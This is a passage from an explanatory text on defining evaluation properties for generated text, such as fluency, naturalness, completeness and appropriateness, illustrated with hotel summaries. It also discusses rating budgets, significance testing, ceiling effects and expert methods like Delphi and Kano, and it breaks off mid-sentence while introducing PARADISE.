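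| Exclusions | Errors that don't slow the reader (grammaticality); long or rare words (readability); false or contradictory statements; foreign-sounding idiom; signs that a machine wrote the text |
| Borderline cases | An error that forces a second reading counts here as well as under grammaticality. Three or more sentences in a row with the same opening count against fluency. |
| Examples | Fluent: "The price covers breakfast and Wi-Fi, but there is no lift." Not fluent: "The hotel has a lift. The hotel has a bar. The hotel has a spa." |

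The site excludes contradictions because it already scores mistakes in content elsewhere. An evaluator using QCET's broader entry could reasonably mark down "There is no lift, so take the lift to the second floor", since the contradiction would make any reader stop.

Readability is closely related to fluency. Some of the papers that Belz, Mille and Howcroft looked at defined it as ease of reading, and others as fluency. In QCET it means the reading ease that school-grade formulas such as Flesch's try to measure, and it improves with common words, short words, short sentences and simple structure. A readable text requires little reading skill, while a fluent text may require a lot but doesn't make a reader with that skill stumble. The example about the lift, the bar and the spa is readable but not fluent, and a well-written legal notice can be fluent but not readable. The "simplicity" in the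 site's adjective ratings belongs with readability.

### Three meanings of naturalness

Raters who call a text natural may mean that it reads easily, that it sounds like a native speaker wrote it, or that a person could have written it. Fluency or readability already covers the first meaning, so the site can drop it. The other two need separate names.

Native-likeness depends on idiom. A French speaker might write "The hotel counts 40 rooms" because French uses its verb for "count" this way. The sentence is grammatical and easy to understand, but an English copywriter would change "counts" to "has". Human-likeness is the degree to which readers would believe that a person wrote the text, and they would easily believe it of this sentence.

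QCET lists native speaker likeness under human-likeness, next to an entry for text that doesn't sound like AI. This is logical because every native speaker is a person, but it causes trouble with questions like "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?", which Belz, Mille and Thomson cite. A rater who suspects that a machine wrote the text will answer no, however idiomatic the English. For native-likeness, QCET should have raters look only for wording that a native speaker would change.

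Today's polished machine prose illustrates the difference between fluency and naturalness. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to be helpful assistants. Both continued the same human-written openings of essays, news articles, stories and other texts, at similar lengths. After the researchers filtered out base-model texts that broke down, the most accurate detector of AI writing flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The assistants had learned the polished phrasing and regular structure that raters prefer, which appears to be much of the reason they were flagged. The study did not measure fluency, and, as the researchers acknowledge,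 detectors are only a stand-in for readers.

Evaluators have good reason to want human-likeness when a text stands in for something a person would write. The questions in *DEEPAMBIGQA* do this, since they test how models handle questions like those people ask. The text continuations in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) do too. Black Americans judged whether they sounded like something a Black American might say, and rated coherence and dialect features separately.

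For hotel summaries, human-likeness is a doubtful goal. "We loved the breakfast, and the owner even lent us an umbrella" sounds human, but it would be a lie, because nobody at the site has stayed there. Travellers who compare ten hotels may also prefer the same facts in the same order every time, which machines do more reliably than people. QCET classes human-likeness as a goodness property, meaning that more is always better, but Belz, Mille and Howcroft had allowed for exceptions such as expressionist poetry, where less fluency may be an improvement. The booking site could treat human-likeness as a feature it doesn't want to maximise, and leave it unscored.

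### Seven hotel sentences

The seven examples below test whether the definitions differ. The verdicts follow the definitions above, and another reader might dispute a few.

| Example | Grammatical | Fluent | Readable | Native-like | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More guests have used the spa than I have." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The guest the porter the manager had hired helped left." | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
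| "The hotel has a lift. The hotel has a bar. The hotel has a spa." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Cancellation within 48 hours of scheduled arrival incurs a charge equivalent to one night's accommodation." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The hotel counts 40 rooms." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Whether you seek adventure or relaxation, the Linden offers the perfect blend of comfort and charm." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
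| "The room, well, we never actually got the room we booked." | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two columns match. The sentence about the spa is fluent but ungrammatical, and the sentence about the porter is grammatical but not fluent. A readability formula that measured only word and sentence length would wrongly give the porter sentence a good score. If the site defined fluency as grammatical correctness, as many chatbot papers did, it would score the porter sentence above the spa sentence, even though readers have trouble only with the porter sentence.

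The *DEEPAMBIGQA* definition has a different problem. Raters who followed it would mark down the 40 rooms for sounding foreign, the perfect blend for sounding like a machine and the porter for being hard to read. All three would get low fluency scores, so the developer would not know whether to fix the idiom, the style or the syntax.

A single scale can also combine properties that don't always improve together. The fluency prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) usefully excludes facts and relevance from the AI judge's score. It assigns a 2 for awkward phrasing or minor grammar mistakes, a 3 for grammatical text that "lacks the nuance or style of a native speaker", and a 4 for text with perfect grammar that is indistinguishable from good human writing. The scale works if every text that sounds human is also grammatical. "The room, well, we never actually got the room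 we booked" plainly sounds human but is ungrammatical in edited prose, so a judge could defend almost any score.

### Whether readers have more than one impression

Someone at the site might object that travellers form a single impression of a sentence, that it sounds right or wrong, and that a rating form with five boxes merely collects it five times. A good deal of evidence supports this. Belz, Mille and Howcroft report that studies often find correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between ratings of apparently very different properties, even where researchers had people rate each property separately. In the German study by Pham and colleagues, one dimension accounted for more than half of the variation in readers' ratings. The linguists' difficulty also supports the objection, because if grammaticality can only be judged through acceptability, a separate grammar score may just measure the overall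 impression again.

However, a strong correlation between ratings of fluency and grammaticality doesn't show that the two are the same property. Belz, Mille and Howcroft also mention a strong correlation between readability and similarity of meaning, which are certainly different, since a readable summary can give the wrong price. Ratings of separate properties will rise and fall together whenever the texts range from broken to good, because a system that makes grammatical errors probably makes other errors too. The same will happen if raters let one impression influence every answer, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

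Leivada and Westergaard sort sentences by whether they are grammatical, acceptable to speakers and easy to process, and find an example of each of the eight combinations. Tubau, Etxeberria and colleagues (2020), in *What Are (Un)Acceptability and (Un)Grammaticality?*, an introduction to a collection of studies on the subject, likewise describe the relation between grammaticality and acceptability as "far from being straightforward".

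Human-likeness can also change while much else stays the same. Anand and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of assistant models that distinguished these models from the base models, and removed it as the assistant models wrote. The best detector then flagged their texts less often, with a drop of at least 73 percentage points for eight of the 11 models. The texts seemed to remain relevant and coherent, but this judgement came from reading examples, so it is weaker than the detection figures.

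The properties are separable, though a particular set of scores may fail to separate them. Linguists designed most of the sentences that separate the properties, and such sentences may be rare among real hotel summaries. A rater who likes the sound of a sentence may also miss its errors, as people do with the sentence about the trip to Russia. Statistical tests can show whether raters distinguished two properties, but only on texts in which the properties differ. The site can search its pilot summaries for cases like the seven in the table. If it finds only sentences that are good on every count or bad on every count, five scores would be hardly more informative than one, and the site could define a single property called "quality of wording", with grammar, flow and idiom as sub-parts.

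## Defining completeness and appropriateness

A definition of completeness or appropriateness has to name what raters compare the text with, because they can't judge either property from the text alone, as they can grammar. A three-sentence hotel summary may be complete for a traveller choosing where to sleep but far from complete for a fire inspector. The same summary may suit the hotel's page but be tactless in an email to a guest whose booking has just fallen through.

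The booking site has been careless in defining completeness. It first scored completeness as the share of the listing's 20 facts that a summary states correctly. Its long list of properties then described completeness as containing "the facts a traveller needs". These are different properties, and ranking the same summaries by each can produce opposite orders.

### Complete compared with what?

Take another hotel on the site, the Harbour House, whose listing also holds 20 facts. System A writes:

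> Escape to the Harbour House, a charming retreat in the fishing quarter. Rooms start at just €80 a night, with a delicious breakfast included and a roof terrace for lazy evenings. If your plans change, you can cancel free of charge until the day before you arrive.

System B writes:

> The Harbour House is a hotel in the fishing quarter with 34 rooms from €80 a night. It has a bar, a sauna, a garden and a library, but no lift. The building dates from 1962.

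Suppose the site has asked travellers what they need to know before booking this hotel and settled on six facts: the neighbourhood, the price, whether the price includes breakfast, the cancellation terms, that there is no lift, and that reception closes at 8 pm. A states five facts, and travellers need all of them except the roof terrace. B states nine, of which travellers need three: the neighbourhood, the price and the lack of a lift.

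| Compared with | Facts to cover | A covers | B covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole listing | 20 | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) |
| What travellers need | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| The question "Where is it, and what does it cost?" | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

Summary B scores higher when completeness is measured against the listing, because every fact counts the same, including the year of construction. A scores higher against travellers' needs, although it has little more than half as many facts. Either summary would fully answer a traveller who asked the site's chat assistant only about location and cost.

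Comparing a text with its whole input suits texts that should include everything in that input. Belz and colleagues restrict QCET's entry for this, Absence of Omissions, to texts that should contain all of their input and nothing else. One of their examples is a weather forecast generator that left something out of 160 of 272 forecasts. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so this entry doesn't fit the booking site.

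For a system that answers questions, it is natural to judge completeness by comparing the answer with the request, but people don't always know what to ask. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, describes a user with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer "Under an eave or awning" covers the whole question but doesn't mention the danger of carbon monoxide.

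DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found that some researchers judge the completeness of a medical chatbot's reply by comparing it with a model answer, while others check whether it addresses every part of the patient's question. The paper's own definition is based on what the patient needs: a reply is incomplete if the missing information could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care.

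A model answer is convenient but may itself be incomplete. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of medical consultations. Every note differed materially from the consultation it recorded. They break down the discrepancies for one collection, where 56% were missing facts. An evaluator who relied on these notes would not notice when a new note left out the same facts.

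### Informativeness, accuracy and length

Completeness is easy to confuse with informativeness, partly because researchers use "informativeness" loosely. Howcroft and colleagues found four meanings for it, including correctness relative to the input and the amount of information in a text. In QCET, it can mean density (a lot of information in few words) or sufficiency (the right amount for the situation). Liang and Li define it for chatbots as the amount of new information in a response.

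Informativeness in these senses can differ from completeness. B's summary of the Harbour House has 36 words, or one fact for every four words, while A's has 47, or one fact for about every nine. B's is therefore denser, although it covers fewer of the facts that travellers need. A traveller who has already searched for hotels in the fishing quarter learns nothing new from being told the neighbourhood, so including it adds nothing to informativeness in Liang and Li's sense, but it still counts towards completeness. Length is also a separate matter, because the longer summary contains fewer facts.

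A definition of completeness should state whether accuracy counts, since a summary can mention a fact but get it wrong. An AI judge's prompt in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of long answers, describes a complete answer as one that covers all parts of the question and "accurately captures the main points". Under this definition, a judge could lower the completeness score for a false statement or a missing one, and the developer would not know which. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), on systems that answer questions about research papers, has separate codes for incomplete and incorrect answers, and evaluators apply both when an answer has both faults.

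The booking site can follow that example. If A gave the price as €60, the price would count as missing under completeness, because the traveller would still lack the right one, and as an error under agreement with the listing.

An accurate text can mislead through what it leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". People in a conversation assume that the other person is cooperating, so they expect, among other things, enough information for the purpose of the conversation. Grice called this the maxim of quantity. A traveller who reads A's summary may reasonably conclude that the hotel has no serious drawbacks, because a helpful writer would have mentioned them. A fact-checker would miss this problem because none of A's sentences is false.

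### Who decides what a reader needs?

The comparison depended on which six facts the site listed as needed. If the site had left breakfast and the cancellation terms off the list, A would have covered two of the remaining four facts and B three, so B would again have scored higher.

Even specialists disagree about what a text should have mentioned. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had flagged in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both did for only 71.

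Evaluators can also agree that a text is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. DeLucia and colleagues looked at medical replies that both a clinician and an AI judge had called incomplete. Another language model compared their explanations and found that they fully agreed on what was missing in 24.6% of cases and named entirely different things in 30.2%. For a reply about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation cited a lack of advice on when to stop exercising and seek care.

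Writing down what makes a fact important seems to help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of clinical details without a written rubric, the grades hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two models that followed a rubric reached 0.66. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different models and different details. Agreement also doesn't make the standard right, since hotel owners could write a rubric that ranks the sauna above the lift.

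Belz and colleagues imagine a company that wants its accommodation summaries to cover "the main selling points". That is a reasonable goal for the hotels, but a summary could meet it without mentioning that a hotel has no lift. To define completeness, the site has to ask travellers what a summary should cover, as it asked them for its long list.

A definition of completeness needs a rule for choosing the required facts, because they differ between hotels. A lift matters in a four-storey hotel but not in a row of bungalows. DeLucia and colleagues' definition suggests that a fact is needed if a traveller who didn't know it could book a room they would regret, or pass over one that would have suited them. Someone would regret booking a hotel without a sauna, so the site has to set a limit. It might include facts that would change the decision of at least one traveller in 20, plus any fact that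 could leave a guest unable to use the room. Information about the lift might change too few decisions to meet the first test, but it meets the second because some guests can't climb stairs.

### Giving some omissions more weight

The calculation so far treats all six needed facts as equally important. An evaluator who disagrees can give each one a weight:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{total weight of the needed facts that the text states correctly}}{\text{total weight of all the needed facts}}$$

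If the lift has a weight of 3 and the other five facts each have a weight of 1, the total weight is 8. A scores 4/8, or 50%, and B scores 5/8, or about 63%. B now scores higher, although A still covers more facts.

Weights don't always matter this much. DeLucia and colleagues scored answers to 1,281 health questions against criteria written by clinicians, once with the clinicians' points and once with equal weights, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.993). But a weight could still determine which of two particular texts scores higher, especially when the list of criteria is short.

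An average can also hide a serious omission, so some evaluators report the worst one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM*. They started with 100 cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, eight language models suggested good and bad actions, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing an opioid. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9, according to whether the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm.

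An action with a score of 7 or more belonged in a good answer, and leaving it out was an error of omission. Recommending an action with a score of 3 or less was an error of commission. Omitting an action with a score of 9 or recommending one with a score of 1 could do severe harm, and Wu and colleagues counted harm as severe only if all three physicians did. A program built on language models then matched each system's answers to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

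Among 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so evaluators who checked only whether the systems' recommendations were correct would have missed most of them. The list also worked for evaluating people's answers, and physicians who could consult a model often left its appropriate suggestions out of their own plans.

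The results depend on how Wu and colleagues defined an omission. Their program often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system or doctor may not have treated as part of the task. The list of actions also began with suggestions from language models, so it could have left out actions that none of them suggested.

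### Completeness and brevity

If completeness means covering every fact in the listing, it conflicts with brevity, because the site allows only three sentences. Fox and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict in their own benchmark, which tests whether facts from a consultation appear in the clinical note, even though a good concise note can leave some of them out.

The conflict is much weaker if completeness means covering what readers need. Here is a third summary of the Harbour House:

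> The Harbour House is in the fishing quarter, with rooms from €80 including breakfast. There is no lift, and reception closes at 8 pm. You can cancel free of charge until the day before you arrive.

It has 36 words, the same as B's, and covers all six needed facts. It would score only 30% against the listing.

Language models asked to be brief don't reliably make this choice. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday questions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each question had two or three critical points, which would change the user's decision or protect them, and some optional points. Cahyono then added a one-line preference for short, simple answers to what the model remembered about the user. The share of answers that missed at least one critical point rose for every model, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78%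 and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Some of the critical points may be debatable, because a language model wrote the lists, a second model checked them and one person reviewed them. But brevity can't explain all the omissions, because Gemini's answer to the generator question included the safety warning in only 23 words.

Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should say as much as the purpose requires and no more. Completeness concerns the first requirement, and an evaluator can score the second separately as the share of stated facts that readers need. A scores 80% on this second measure (four of five facts) and B scores 33% (three of nine). With separate scores, A's developers can see that they should add the lift, and B's developers can see that they should drop the library.

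If the site extended its list to the needs of families, cyclists and dog owners, the list might reach 15 facts, and even a good writer would struggle to fit them all in. The site would then have to allow longer summaries, write different ones for different travellers, or accept that no summary can score 100%. Giving the most important facts more weight would help rank the summaries, but it wouldn't make room for more facts.

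For now, the site might define completeness like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Class | Content; compared with a list of needed facts; correctness, since a perfect summary omits nothing on the list |
| Unit | One summary |
| Scope | The share of needed facts that the summary states correctly. The site draws up the list for each hotel before anyone sees the summaries, and includes only facts that the listing contains. |
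| Exclusions | Unneeded facts (concision); other false statements (agreement with the listing); number of words (length) |
| Borderline cases | "A grand staircase leads to your room" doesn't state that there is no lift. "See the listing for access details" doesn't either, but raters note that the summary points to the gap. |
| Examples | For the Harbour House, A covers four of six needed facts and B covers three. |

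### What appropriateness covers

QCET defines an appropriate text as one that suits a given context, group of speakers or audience. Belz and colleagues distinguish this from naturalness, which concerns how likely people are to encounter a text in that situation rather than whether it should be used there. "A charming retreat" is natural on a hotel page but may be inappropriate on a site that promises plain facts. "Nobody will let you in after 8 pm" is unusual in a hotel summary but would be useful to a traveller on a late train.

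Content can be inappropriate even when it is true and on topic. Belz and colleagues mention a system that wrote medical reports for the parents of premature babies. Its developers tried adding reassuring statements and had parents rate how well the text took account of their emotional state. Suppose the Harbour House listing says that the owner reopened the hotel after her husband died. The fact may be accurate and moving, but it doesn't belong in a summary for strangers comparing prices.

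Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys towards the reader or the subject. The same fact can be given in different tones. "There is no lift" is neutral and "Sorry, there is no lift" is apologetic. "There is no lift, so pack light!" is cheerful, and would probably annoy a traveller who uses a wheelchair.

In linguistics, register is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, including its vocabulary, grammar and ways of addressing people. A contract might read "Cancellation within 24 hours of arrival shall incur a charge", a website "You can cancel free of charge until the day before", and a text message "cancel whenever, no stress". Formality is part of register, and QCET treats it as a feature. Two texts can be equally formal and still differ in register, as a recipe and a weather forecast do.

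A text also has to suit the reader's situation. QCET has an entry for whether a system chose the right type of response, including whether it should have responded at all. If a guest tells the site's chat assistant that there is smoke in the corridor, a polite and accurate summary of the facilities is the wrong kind of text. Length can matter too. Belz and colleagues cite a study in which experts from the UK's national weather agency judged whether generated forecasts were an appropriate length.

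### Audience and culture

The same text can be appropriate for one audience and not for another, so an appropriateness score means little without a stated audience. Another QCET example is a study that asked people which of two summaries of a news story was more suitable for a child. They would probably have chosen the other summary if asked about a financial trader.

Translation shows how appropriateness depends on culture. A German version of a hotel page has to address the reader as *du* or *Sie*, a choice English doesn't offer. A student hostel can use the familiar *du*, while many business travellers would expect *Sie*. Japanese hotels normally address guests in honorific language, so a literal translation of B's plain sentences could sound curt. A rater who read only the English would have no reason to object to either version.

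Johnson and colleagues found that workshop participants disagreed on a third of the pictures, even though the pictures showed objects from their own cultures. The site should therefore ask several people from the audience it names.

### How appropriateness becomes a catch-all

Almost any fault in a text is inappropriate in some sense. On a booking site, a wrong price, a missing fact, a spelling mistake and a joke about bedbugs are all inappropriate. Raters who are given the word "appropriate" without a definition can mark a text down for any of these, and their average score then resembles a rating of overall quality.

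Liang and Li found that 12 of the 105 chatbot papers they read used appropriateness, and that it amounted to an overall impression of a response on several criteria. Some papers tried to define such general terms with lists like "natural, relevant and informative", which only repeated other properties. Liang and Li advise against using the term "appropriateness". In Howcroft and colleagues' sample, some questions to raters combined appropriateness with the amount of information in the text or its correctness relative to the input. Wu and colleagues use the term in a different sense, common in medicine, where an action is appropriate if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

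Grice's other maxims help to decide what to take out of appropriateness. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and the site covers this under agreement with the listing. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the site's list of needed facts covers much of that. The maxim of manner concerns clarity, brevity and order, which belong under the separate properties of clarity, length and fluency. Grice mentioned that people also follow social maxims, such as "Be polite", but he left them outside his four groups. These social maxims are a good starting point for what appropriateness should still cover once the other properties are defined.

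The site could also drop the term "appropriateness", as Liang and Li recommend, and score tone and register separately. That would work for most summaries, but neither tone nor register covers the owner's bereavement or the reply to a guest who smells smoke. Keeping appropriateness as a separate property lets raters record such cases.

### A definition that names the situation

A usable definition describes the situation in enough detail for a rater to imagine it, then lists the violations that count:

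| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Situation | An adult who has not booked yet is comparing hotels on a phone, on the British version of the site. The traveller may have a disability, may be travelling with children, and may be travelling for a sad reason. |
| Class | Whole text; compared with this situation; correctness, since raters count violations |
| Unit | One summary |
| Content violations | Private details about staff or guests; remarks about the traveller's body, beliefs or family |
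| Tone violations | Pressure to book ("don't miss out"); jokes about safety, illness or access |
| Register violations | Legal or trade wording ("the guest shall vacate"); slang |
| Situation violations | Instructions for people who have already booked ("turn left at reception"); answers to questions that nobody asked |
| Exclusions | Missing facts (completeness); false statements (agreement with the listing); empty praise (plain tone); awkward sentences (fluency) |

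Neither summary of the Harbour House contains a violation. A's "charming retreat" and "lazy evenings" are promotional, but the site already counts them under plain tone. If most summaries pass, this property won't help choose between A and B, but it can catch a rare summary that would embarrass the site.

Counting violations changes the kind of property being measured. QCET classifies appropriateness as a goodness property, and a summary could avoid every violation in the table and still seem cold to a grieving traveller. During the pilot, raters should therefore have a box for problems outside the listed categories. If several raters describe the same problem, the site can add it to the list before freezing the definition. The list still won't cover how well one text suits the reader compared with another. The site could ask raters to judge that separately, as long as it specifies who the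 reader is.

The violations apply only to the situation in the top row. Suppose the site later reuses its summaries in booking confirmation emails. "Rooms from €80" was helpful to someone comparing hotels, but it would annoy a guest who has just paid €130 for the last room.

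## Choosing which properties to measure

The booking site now has definitions for completeness, fluency and several other properties on its list of 17, and it could define the rest in the same way. But each property it scores takes up raters' time and adds another chance of a misleading result. Space in a paper is also limited, though *Evaluating NLG systems* suggests putting extra results in an appendix.

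### What each property costs

Suppose both systems summarise the same 150 hotels and three people rate every summary. Measuring one property then requires 2 × 150 × 3 = 900 ratings, which take five hours at 20 seconds each. Two properties would take 10 hours, six would take 30, and the whole list would take 85.

Twenty seconds is reasonable for deciding whether a short text reads smoothly. A rater who has to check facts against a hotel listing might need a minute, which would raise the rating time to 15 hours for each property measured.

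One question per property may not be enough. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) doubt that a single rating can capture something as complex as fluency, and they advise asking several questions. They surveyed conference papers from 2018 and found that researchers most often used one rating for each property. Asking three questions about each of two properties takes as many ratings as asking one question about each of six, so with a fixed budget, measuring each property more carefully means measuring fewer of them.

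Raters also get tired. If three people share 30 hours of rating, each works for 10 hours, and someone who has read 250 hotel summaries may rate the last ones differently from the first. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest shorter sessions, which require more people. They also cite a study in which ratings of different properties correlated more strongly when people answered all the questions about a text together. The site could ask about one property at a time, but raters would then have to reread every summary for each property.

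Spreading the ratings over more people can also help an analysis detect smaller differences, provided it accounts for some raters being stricter than others. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows this by varying the number of annotators from 3 to 75 while keeping the number of documents and ratings fixed. Thirty people who rate 30 summaries each would therefore serve the site better than three people who rate all 300, although both designs produce 900 ratings.

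### More tests, more false findings

The site wants to know whether a difference between A and B would hold for other hotels, so it runs a significance test on each property. At the usual 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two systems that are equally good. If the site runs six independent tests and the systems don't differ on any of the six properties, the chance of at least one false finding is

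$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

With all 17 properties, the chance is 58%. The site might then choose A for its better "clarity" when the difference was only luck.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the six properties then has to pass at about 0.83%. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or below, but it also makes each test more likely to miss a real difference. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To keep that power after the correction, the site needs more hotels, by a factor of

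$$\left(\frac{2.64 + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 1.5$$

Here 1.96 and 2.64 are the thresholds that a test statistic must exceed at the 5% and 0.83% levels, and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power. If 150 hotels were enough for one property, the site needs about 230 for six. If it stays at 150, its power on each property drops to about 57%. With two properties the factor is 1.2, so about 180 hotels are enough. After the correction, rating six properties takes 46 hours and rating two takes 12.

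This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. Ratings of different properties usually rise and fall together. When they do, the chance of a false finding is below 26% and the correction is stricter than necessary, but the site is also paying for six sets of ratings that provide much less information than six independent sets would.

The site can avoid most of the correction by naming one or two main properties before it sees any scores. It can treat the rest as exploratory, using them to suggest ideas but not to decide which system wins. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend this distinction. They also recommend registering the plan publicly, because researchers who make such choices after seeing the data can present almost any finding as significant.

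Even the starting figure of 150 hotels may be too low. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports how the power of human evaluations of news summaries varies with the gap between two systems' ROUGE scores. When the gap was one or two points, power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries and about 0.50 with 500. Studies of the usual size, 50 to 100 summaries, reached 0.80 only when the gap was above five points.

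Most evaluations are small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) covers rating experiments from a 2019 conference, of which 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. Smaller experiments also tended slightly to report larger differences, as expected if small samples exaggerate them. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, evaluators need more judgements to tell better systems apart, because those systems' texts differ less often and in subtler ways.

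If the site wants to compare two AI judges by how closely their scores match people's, it may need far more ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models using mean absolute error, a common measure of the gap between model and human scores. The difference became statistically significant only with at least 25 ratings of each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 human ratings for a single property.

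### Deciding which properties to keep

The site can ask four questions about each candidate property, starting with how much harm a failure does and to whom. Using the word "nestled" in every summary only bores travellers, while a wrong price causes an argument at the front desk. A missing warning about the lift may leave a guest unable to reach the room, and harm that severe counts even if it affects few travellers.

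The site should also consider whether the two systems are likely to differ on each property. "Truth about the hotel" is important, but both systems work from the same listing, so an outdated listing will lead to errors in both summaries. The site should check its listings separately from the comparison of A and B. For other properties, the pilot summaries roughly show whether the systems differ.

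Properties may overlap. The "warnings" on the site's list are facts that travellers need, so they are part of completeness. The site could give them extra weight in the completeness score, or report them on a separate line, without paying for another set of ratings.

Finally, the site has to be able to measure the property with the people, time and texts it has. Raters can't judge variety from one summary, and measuring usefulness for booking takes weeks of live traffic. If failing on a property would do serious harm but the site can't measure it yet, the report should list it as unmeasured, so that a manager doesn't assume the site has checked it.

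Failures on a property can be harmful even when the systems being compared barely differ on it. Grammatical errors would embarrass the site, for example, but neither system makes many. Such properties are common in evaluations of modern systems, and evaluators need to handle them differently.

### When nearly every text gets full marks

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly all texts receive the top score, so the scores don't distinguish between systems. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,600 news summaries that three experts had each rated from 1 to 5. The median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a program that always printed 5 would have matched their median on all of those.

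Sixteen neural summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. All 16 are older than today's language models, and Haldar and colleagues note that current systems would make fewer surface errors. The ceiling on fluency scores is therefore probably a bigger problem now.

Suppose that 14% of A's summaries for the booking site and 10% of B's get less than full marks for fluency. Among 150 summaries from each system, that is 21 against 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. The site would need about 1,000 summaries from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

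Choosing raters who use more of the scale won't necessarily help. Five crowdworkers also rated each of the 1,600 summaries, and their fluency scores were more spread out. But their median ratings agreed with the experts' less than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.39), so the wider spread wasn't evidence of finer judgement.

A property can matter even when every text scores 5 on it. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest that two texts might inform readers equally well despite differing in fluency, as long as both reach some minimum fluency. For a property like that, the site can set a pass mark and count the failures, perhaps with one person reading each summary. Even if none of 150 summaries fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 2% (roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries).

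### Asking experts what matters

Colleagues will disagree about how harmful a failure is, so the site may want an orderly way to combine their opinions. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the researchers send them a summary of the group's answers, and the experts answer again. This repeats until the answers hardly change. The anonymity makes it hard for a senior colleague to dominate.

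Valdivia and Burelli (2025), in *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, applied this method to video game stories. They took 23 story qualities from a review of earlier research and asked 10 experts, some in narrative design and some in the technical side of games, to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. No quality had a median below 3, so none was removed in this round, and 18 of the 23 had a median of at least 3.5. The experts also proposed two more, a distinctive narrative voice and a good fit with the story's genre, which brought the list to 25.

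These results come from the first round only, and a second might have narrowed the list. But the question encouraged high scores, since an expert who rates one quality at a time can call everything important. The site could force a choice by giving each person 10 points to divide among the 17 candidates.

Valdivia and Burelli also had the experts sort the qualities using the Kano model, a scheme from research on customer satisfaction. Normally, customers say how they would feel if a feature were present and how they would feel if it were absent. The pair of answers puts the feature into one of five classes:

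| Class | When present | When absent | Example from the study | Possible hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-have | Customers hardly notice | They are very dissatisfied | Grammaticality | The correct price |
| Performance | More of it satisfies them more | They are dissatisfied | Coherence | The facts that travellers need |
| Delighter | They are pleased | They don't mind | Surprise | A memorable detail about the building |
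| Indifferent | They don't mind | They don't mind | Variety across stories | Sounding as if a person wrote it |
| Reverse | They are dissatisfied | They are satisfied | None | Advertising language |

The experts classed 13 qualities as performance qualities, six as must-haves and three as delighters. Variety was the only one they expected to leave players indifferent, although they had given it a median importance of 4. Avoiding offensive content had a median of only 3, among the lowest, but they classed it as a must-have. A site that kept only the qualities with the highest importance ratings could easily drop a must-have like avoiding offensive content.

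The classes are also more useful than importance ratings for planning an evaluation. A must-have needs a pass mark, because exceeding the minimum doesn't increase satisfaction. A performance property is a good basis for comparing A with B, since every improvement does increase satisfaction. In this study, however, the experts predicted players' reactions, and Valdivia and Burelli had not yet surveyed the players. The booking site could ask travellers the paired questions from the start.

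### Estimating importance from satisfaction

People may not know which qualities affect their own opinions. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* (1997) to estimate these qualities from data for spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that give train times. Earlier researchers had compared two such services. The one that asked callers to confirm each detail completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers could not tell whether success or speed mattered more.

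PARADISE defines a system's performance $P$ as

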